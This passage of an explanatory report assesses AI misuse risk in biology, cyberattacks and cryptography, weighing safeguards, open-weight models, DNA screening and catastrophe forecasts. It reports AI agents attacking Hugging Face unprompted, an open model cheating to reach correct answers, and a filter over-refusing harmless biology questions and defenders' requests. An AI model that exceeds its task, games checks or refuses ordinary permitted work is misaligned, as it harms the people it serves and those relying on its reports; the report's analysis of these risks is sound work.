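Both studies tested novices, but trained scientists were behind Aum's biological programme and, according to the FBI, the anthrax letters. All five of Anthropic's biological cases also involved scientists.

Some biosecurity researchers therefore think that help to experts matters more than help to novices. An expert knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer, and may be stuck on only one or two problems, while a novice has to get past dozens. Experts will probably also benefit first as models improve, so a government that waited for novices to succeed in a trial would get its warning late.

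The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale, and that a million of the world's eight billion people have the relevant training. That would give about 8,000 dangerous novices and one dangerous expert. If AI gave each novice a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 0.08. If it raised the expert's chance from 10% to 20%, the number would rise by 0.1. These figures are made up, but they show how two people who disagree about only one or two unknown quantities could reach opposite conclusions about which group to study.

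The evidence about experts all comes from written plans, not laboratory work. In early 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes the overall benefit as mild at most and not statistically significant. Accuracy rose more for the experts (0.88 points on a ten-point scale) than for the students (0.25 points).

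Later models helped more. In a trial that Anthropic described in its 2026 safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even their best plans were not fully workable.

The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site's data offer little support for this. In the cell-growing task, participants with more biology experience did not benefit significantly more from AI than those with less. But nobody in the trial had much experience, so it could not show how much AI helps biology graduates or virologists.

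Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts. METR explains that experts are harder to recruit than students, that success is harder to define when the research is new, and that such research needs closer supervision because it could produce something dangerous.

In the near future, trained people seem to be the greater worry. They face fewer obstacles, and these are often gaps in knowledge, which AI is good at filling. Biology graduates may deserve the most attention, since there are far more of them than virologists and they are far more capable than the average person.

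### How far models have moved since 2025

While Active Site was running its trial, companies released four new leading models. Zhang and colleagues' study included Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5, Fable and Mythos. When a trial takes months to run and analyse, many people will have stopped using the models it tested by the time the results come out.

Newer tests suggest that the change is large. *ABC-Bench* (June 2026) tests AI agents on multi-step tasks that need both biology and programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In a separate demonstration, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. Such a robot could do some of the manual work that novices find hard, although an attacker would need access to one.

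The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that AI could outperform biologists with doctorates at working out why an experiment had failed.

Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that the models wouldn't help, though it doesn't show that they would.

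The only newer trial with novices settles very little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a study in which ten novices used the company's Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Both groups had AI, so the study did not compare AI with the internet. It included no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

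A full repeat of Active Site's trial would be much more informative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat with double the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

### Cyberattacks in late 2026

AI faces fewer obstacles in cyberattacks because the whole job can be done on computers. An agent can find a weakness, write the code to exploit it and copy the data without anyone learning a manual skill. In July, OpenAI's agents did much of this to Hugging Face without being told to attack it.

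In its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned about AI-powered attacks on advanced systems, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*).

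In August, technology companies made a similar prediction in an industry letter, saying they expected AI attacks to become more numerous and more complicated over the following months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They also argued that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

Days later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company set that threshold in 2025 for models that could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release Astra widely but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

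The abilities of the best models therefore don't show what attackers can do today. Most of the people in Anthropic's records were using models at least a step behind the best, but they still stole data on a large scale. Trusted testers can use the stronger models to fix software before criminals get similar ones, but the fixes protect only people who install them.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

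Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. Banks, messaging apps and software updates depend on it, so a serious failure would affect many systems at once.

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither result affected any system in use.

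The next discovery was more serious. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected.

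The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two American government notices from 2 December. In its own notice, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a joint notice from the agency and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be right, because a weakness that takes great effort to exploit might endanger military secrets long before it endangers online purchases.

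Outsiders cannot check the details of the discovery, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed it as new and valid. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

The usual measure of uplift does not fit this case well. In the laboratory trial, researchers tested whether AI could help novices do what experts already know how to do. Here AI helped experts find weaknesses that nobody is known to have found before, so an internet search could not have revealed them.

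Attackers do not have the methods, unless someone has found them independently and kept quiet. But the companies point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and two teams have already found such weaknesses separately. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move to the new standards in several years' time, but have brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. Many hospitals, utilities and small firms will take longer. Even switching quickly can't protect encrypted data that a spy has already copied and stored, hoping to read it later.

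## Can AI systems be designed so that they are hard to misuse?

Companies can make an AI system much harder to misuse while it runs on their own servers, but they can't prevent all misuse without turning away many honest users. Most of their safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model. In late 2026 the best downloadable models were roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a dangerous ability may delay attackers by less than a year. Preventing harm therefore depends heavily on defences outside the model, such as checks on DNA orders.

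### From training data to account bans

Before training, developers can remove dangerous material from the text a model will learn from. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this with small models, removing text related to biological threats. The models knew much less about the subject, even after a good deal of retraining, and did no worse at unrelated tasks. But removing such text does little to stop someone who already has the information and wants help applying it, and it makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

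Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples and rewarding the right responses. This stops many people who ask openly for something dangerous. It is less reliable when a request gives no sign of its purpose, because the model has only the user's words as evidence.

A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that scores requests and answers and intervenes when a score is too high. A company can improve it without retraining the main model. Anthropic's Fable 5 often passes a flagged request to a weaker model, which the company calls a fallback, instead of refusing it. Filters are good at catching requests that resemble known dangerous ones but worse at catching unfamiliar ones.

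AI companies check who users are before giving them access to the most sensitive abilities. The Irish Times (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have "trusted access" programmes for vetted users. Dario Amodei has suggested building on the rules drug companies already follow for handling dangerous materials. Vetting keeps out most strangers, but it also keeps out honest scientists who lack a well-known employer. It would be weakest against a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and if that is right, he would have passed almost any check.

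Finally, companies monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and ban some users. Monitoring can reveal a project that isn't apparent from any single message, but often only after the user has received some help. Banned users can also go to a competitor. Customers with confidential data may not want an AI company to store their conversations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned system that keeps business customers' data on infrastructure they control while still checking for misuse.

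Researchers at RAND argue that no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times, and recommend combining several. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one request in 1,000, gets past all three. But a request that looks like ordinary science to one safeguard will probably look that way to the others, so the true figure could be much closer to one in 10.

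Companies can measure how often their safeguards block test questions, and OpenAI offers $50,000 to vetted outsiders who can break its biological safeguards. It is much harder to find out whether safeguards would stop a real attack. Steph Guerra of RAND told reporters that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a biological weapon.

### A request that would serve a vaccine and a weapon

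Suppose someone asks which mutations would let a virus escape the immunity that current vaccines provide. The answer could help a vaccine developer prepare a better vaccine or help an attacker look for a more dangerous virus.

Bayes' rule shows why a better filter would not solve this problem:

odds of malice after reading = odds before × P(request | malicious) / P(request | honest).

If malicious and honest people are equally likely to send a request, reading it doesn't change the odds that the sender is malicious. Anthropic accepted this limit in its September report, according to The Free Press Journal. The company wrote that a classifier cannot allow the scientific benefit and prevent the harm at the same time, because both depend on the same knowledge.

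The company then has to compare the expected harm with the expected benefit. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask is malicious, and a full answer gives that person an extra one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths per answer is

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the medical benefits save more than one life per 1,000 answers, answering everyone is better than refusing everyone. Vetting could be better still. If it excluded 99% of the malicious people and 10% of the honest ones, it would remove nearly all the harm and keep about 90% of the benefit. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to calculate which policy is best. A company that fears a much deadlier attack could reasonably refuse to answer.

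Companies can also use evidence from outside the request. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic was suspicious partly because of the link to a military institute. The link is relevant, but military institutes also develop vaccines, so Anthropic may have banned people who were working on a treatment.

A company could also design its AI system to explain the general biology but withhold the experimental details. That would satisfy most students but be much less useful to a vaccine developer, who needs the same details as an attacker.

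### Why rare misuse produces so many false alarms

Suppose an AI company receives 10 million biology requests a day, and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would catch 95 dangerous requests a day, but it would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones.

In general, the share of flagged requests that are really dangerous is

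*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the share of all requests that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous requests that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. When *b* is tiny, even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than real ones.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous share of all flags |
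|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 95 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.15% | About 15,000 | 95 | About 1 in 160 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 95 | About 1 in 12 |

In the first row, a company would need more than 1,000 human reviewers working eight-hour days to spend five minutes on every flag. It could make the filter less sensitive, but the filter would then usually miss more of the dangerous requests.

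Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms when it launched Fable 5. It said on the launch page that the safeguards were deliberately cautious and that they were stricter than ideal. In July, users posted screenshots of the system flagging questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and about the main open problems in cancer research, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*.

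The company then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, the improvement shown between the first two rows of the table. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

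The remaining burden therefore falls mostly on professional researchers. A student may never notice the filter, but a virologist could trigger it many times a day and might lose the best model for the work where it could do the most good. A fallback disrupts their work less than a refusal because they still get an answer, though it may be a worse one.

False alarms can also hurt people defending themselves. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (in Japanese) reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai).

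### What changes when anyone can download the model

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't filter requests, vet users or ban accounts, and users can train away the model's refusals. The only safeguard likely to last is the model's lack of dangerous knowledge, and users can supply some of that knowledge. The developer also can't take back the copies if it later discovers a dangerous ability. Companies that host open-weight models for customers can still add filters, but people can avoid using those companies.

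Some leading open-weight models rarely refuse harmful requests, even before anyone alters them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit. Its successor, GLM-5.3, refused none of 13 simulated cyberattacks set by the security company Irregular and completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

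Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by asking how long ago a closed model first did equally well. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka did this with general benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (in Japanese). The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and it grew because no better open model followed.

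Open-weight models seem to be further behind the frontier in cybersecurity than they are overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October, compared with an overall lag of four months in May. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

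| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days | HeadTopics |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Raschka compared open models only with closed models that the public can use, so the lag behind the companies' unreleased models is longer. The best open models also need expensive hardware, which is an obstacle for someone acting alone but not for a government. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the recommended setup for Kimi K3, an earlier version, has 64 or more AI chips, and that models small enough for a single server do noticeably worse.

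Open-weight models are cheap, researchers can study them closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Hugging Face might have taken longer to contain its intruders without one. But a developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its ways to keep the model from people who want to do harm.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that developers and governments expect too much of the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on who receives it and what that person does with it, which the model has no way to check. For example, a phishing email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger is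 in the web page or file, which the model never receives. To avoid writing any such message, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

They conclude that defence belongs mostly downstream, at the later points an attack has to pass. Email providers can scan attachments, browsers can warn about dangerous sites, and banks can delay suspicious payments. These defences also work against attackers who use an open-weight model or no AI at all. The argument fits their wider view of AI as a normal technology.

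Uren (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about cyberattacks in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He argues that open-weight models are now so close to the best closed ones that nobody can keep powerful hacking abilities from attackers any longer, so organisations have to prepare for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing, and the vaccine request is similar. But two models can differ in how much they help the same attacker in the same circumstances, so design still matters. It matters most for knowledge that few people need and that could do enormous harm. A company could vet most of the people who work with dangerous viruses, though not everyone who writes emails.

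### Checking DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, which laboratories often buy from specialist companies. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains that his company and others screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This can stop an attacker whatever AI model they used, but screening has so far been voluntary for American companies, and those that don't screen can win business from those that do.

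On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy on synthetic DNA, which the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block jobs that the screening software hasn't approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

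The policy's main weakness is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It wouldn't apply to a cult with its own money, such as Aum Shinrikyo. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to. NIST's work also depends on funding that it may not receive. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026, in Chinese) reports that experts cautiously praised the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

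Two bills in Congress could extend screening to all American suppliers. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, calls for mandatory screening, and its signatories include Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that an American law might also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

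Screening software also needs regular updates. An October 2025 study in *Science* found that some proteins redesigned by AI could escape detection in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Almost one supplier in five might still not do both, so they also want to keep attackers from learning which ones.

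### Patching software and spotting outbreaks

In cybersecurity the main downstream defence is patching, which means fixing a flaw and getting the fix to users. AI can help defenders find flaws, but it also leaves them less time to patch. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Software makers can deliver fixes faster, though a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on equipment that keeps patients alive.

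Detecting a pandemic early can save many lives because each round of infection is larger than the last. If every infected person infects three others, health authorities that notice the outbreak two rounds earlier face about a ninth as many new cases.

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory have helped develop portable equipment that can identify a pathogen from its genetic material in under 30 minutes, including some previously unknown threats, according to DVIDS's *Joint Service Program Delivers Genetic Intelligence for the Modern Battlefield*. The equipment is meant for troops in the field. A country would need much wider testing to notice an outbreak in time, and its government would have to act on the warning. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University regards DNA screening as only one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, 王 reports. These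 would also help against natural outbreaks.

### Attacks that outrun the defence

Downstream defences work best when people can repair the damage and learn from it. A bank can refund a fraud victim and improve its checks before the next attempt. That might not be possible with an engineered pandemic. Vaccine makers worked at record speed against COVID-19, but almost 11 months passed between January 2020, when the virus's genetic sequence was published, and that December, when Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine. A deadlier disease could kill a great many people in that time.

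For attacks like that, restricting a model is worthwhile even if the restriction lasts only until open-weight models catch up. A six-month delay could give governments time to extend DNA screening or stockpile protective equipment, but not to build new vaccine factories. Hindustan Times reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

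Anthropic and OpenAI are also using delay by withholding the methods behind their cryptographic discoveries, which gives banks, hospitals and governments time to change their encryption.

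## How likely do experts and forecasters think a catastrophe is?

In mid-2026 a panel of experts estimated a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050. Another panel gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but it counted much smaller disasters as catastrophes, including any that cost more than $100 billion. Neither panel estimated the chance that misuse would end civilisation, and there are no past cases to check such an estimate against.

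### Multiplying the steps

A common way to estimate this kind of risk is to multiply four numbers:

expected catastrophes a year = *N* × *a* × *s* × *c*

Here *N* is the number of people able to make an attempt, *a* is each person's chance of trying in a given year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *c* is the chance that a success reaches the scale in question. Suppose 100,000 people are able, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, half of all attempts succeed, and a tenth of the successes are large enough. The result is 0.005, which is small enough to treat as a probability of about 0.5% a year. Over a decade, that adds up to about 5%.

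AI could raise *N* by teaching people skills and *s* by correcting their mistakes. It might also raise *a*, since people are more willing to try something they expect to work. *c* depends on the scale of the attack, and could be 20% for one that kills 10,000 people and close to zero for one that ends civilisation.

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, estimated these numbers for one kind of attack in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). In his scenario, one person or a group of up to five, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. This leaves out governments and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, so he suggests treating the result as a lower bound for the overall biological risk.

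Righetti first counts the people who would succeed if they tried, and then asks how many would try. These are his central estimates without further help from AI, with the last row worked out from the others:

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have enough money for the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
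| Could also get the materials and evade the police | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

The laboratory figures are low partly because Righetti assumes that only about 8% of people who put in a month of work would still be trying after a year. He based this on past bomb plots, a survey and other evidence, and checked it against studies of diets and gym memberships.

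The last row adds up to about 0.0087 attacks a year. Righetti thinks about 20% of attacks would grow into an epidemic. He combines a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right design and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Multiplying 0.0087 by 20% gives 0.17% a year. Righetti also ran 100,000 simulations using ranges instead of single numbers and got 0.15%.

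Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and also helps attackers plan. The success rate in the laboratory rises to 40% for biologists with doctorates, 11% for graduates and 1% for everyone else. He also assumes that graduates and everyone else become twice as likely to try. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1.0%.

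AI's help also changes the main source of danger. Biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the expected attacks in the table without AI's help, but less than a fifth with it, when science graduates make up more than 60%. This partly settles the argument over whether to worry about experts or novices. Experts are the greater danger until AI's instruction is good enough, and then graduates are, because there are far more of them.

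Nobody has shown that AI has reached that point. In the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, novices with AI did no better on the main tasks than novices without it, and nobody has published a repeat with current models.

### Twelve thousand expected deaths

Righetti estimates that the expected number of deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, an increase of 12,000. This is an average over many possible years, in nearly all of which nobody would die. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives the average toll of an epidemic in his model:

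12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million.

His own estimate of the deaths in such an epidemic is higher, at about 2.5 million. This is probably because his headline results are medians from the simulations, and multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the product.

Starting an epidemic that killed 1.4 million people would be a terrible crime, but the epidemic would kill about one person in 6,000 worldwide. COVID-19 caused roughly ten times as many excess deaths in its first two years, and no country's institutions collapsed. Even the top of Righetti's range, 10 million deaths, is below COVID-19's toll over those two years.

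Righetti estimated severity from studies of past epidemics, and much of the average death toll in those studies comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without such extreme cases, most of the averages fall from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million. The extreme cases are the ones that matter for the survival of civilisation, and there are too few of them to study well. If AI could also help attackers find new viruses with pandemic potential, Righetti's estimate rises to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

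He acknowledges that his estimates are very uncertain, and his 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic caused with AI's help runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) reviewed the work and entered their own numbers. Their middle estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and the number of deaths they expected rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

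The hardest number to estimate is how many people would try. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years of someone with a science degree who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available. But public records may miss most attempts. They show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, while some specialists told him the true figure was above ten a year. If records of interest in viruses are equally incomplete, the risk could be 30 times higher than they suggest.

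### If many people could each end civilisation

John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, examined the extreme case in which every attack succeeds and ends civilisation. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to know whether this could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. His model has only two numbers: *E*, the number of people (or groups) able to destroy civilisation, and *P*, the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is

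(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*).

Setting this to one half gives the median survival time, which is approximately

0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years.

If 10,000 people have the means to end civilisation and each has a one-in-10-million chance of using it in a year, the median time until civilisation ends is about 700 years, with a 1% chance that it ends in the first ten. If a million people have the means and each has the same yearly chance of using it, the median falls to seven years. To bring it back to 700, each person's chance would have to be a hundred times lower, at one in a billion a year, which Sotos calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

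Sotos based the figure of a million on an imagined future in which hospitals around the world employ that many people to write genetic programs and package them in viruses to treat cancer. He also found that about 180,000 people had each published at least five scientific articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. But publishing on genetics does not make someone able to end civilisation, and *E* for biological weapons may well be zero today. For nuclear weapons, he puts *E* at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

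Righetti's numbers show how much depends on the assumption that every attack ends civilisation. He estimates that the chance of an attack is about 1% a year even without more help from AI. If each attack ended civilisation, Sotos's formula would give a median survival time of only 70 years. But Righetti expects only one attack in five to kill at least 10,000 people. If one attack in 10,000 ended civilisation, the median would be 700,000 years.

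Sotos defends his pessimism partly by arguing, as Amodei does, that defenders have to organise a huge response while the disease spreads by itself. He adds that attackers can try a different attack whenever defenders find an answer to one. These are good reasons to think that some attacks would get past the defences, but not that each of those would bring down every society on Earth.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether technology might eventually make Sotos's assumption true. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck rather than wisdom.

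Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or collected all the world's glass. He expects nihilists, extortionists and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities.

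The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom argues that states can't currently stop small groups from breaking the law reliably, and that no institution can reliably solve global problems. He also argues that human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is about 1.2 billion people, more than 800 times the average death toll implied by Righetti's model.

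Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis has no date or probability attached, so it can't be compared directly with the forecasts. It does describe the kind of invention to watch for, a weapon that is both very destructive and very easy to make. An AI system that could guide almost anyone through making a deadly pandemic virus would be close to his imaginary bomb. Bostrom thinks full protection against such inventions would require constant surveillance of everyone, which could itself help a tyrant stay in power.

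### What biosecurity experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* was the largest survey on AI and biological weapons when it appeared in July 2025. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

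The experts thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around the safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the increase caused by AI.

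That result depends on stronger protection than the world has. The experts were asked to imagine that the most advanced models were closed, but today anyone can download models that are only months behind the best. They also imagined that major economies required DNA screening, but the new American policy covers only researchers with federal funding.

Righetti's estimates and this survey both have the yearly risk rising from a few tenths of a percent to between 1% and 1.5%. This agreement is weaker evidence than two separate studies would be, because Righetti used answers from the same 68 people for several steps of his model, counted only lone attackers, and set a lower threshold for deaths.

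### A one-in-five chance by 2030

The most alarming recent figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, industry, government and civil society, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

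The experts rated 24 risks, but each gave probabilities only for those within their expertise. One category covered people using AI to build or improve cyber weapons, autonomous weapons or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, or using weapons to cause mass harm. The average estimate was a 21% chance that this category would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify those efforts, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a strict law.

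For the concentration of power among those who control AI, the experts gave 18%, or 11% with such efforts. This category includes ordinary economic inequality as well as the seizure of power that Dario Amodei fears.

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. On the full scale in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, any of the following would qualify: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, or civilisation-scale harm to democracy or privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". Readers would not guess from this description that a purely financial disaster would also count.

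The world economy produces $100 billion in about eight hours, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that to the United States in 2005. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, cost about $10 billion, so an attack ten times as costly would reach the $100 billion threshold even if nobody died. An expert could reasonably think such an attack has a one-in-five chance of happening within five years and almost no chance of threatening civilisation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their thresholds may not be equally serious, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to measure.

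It would also be a mistake to combine the risks as if they were separate. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be

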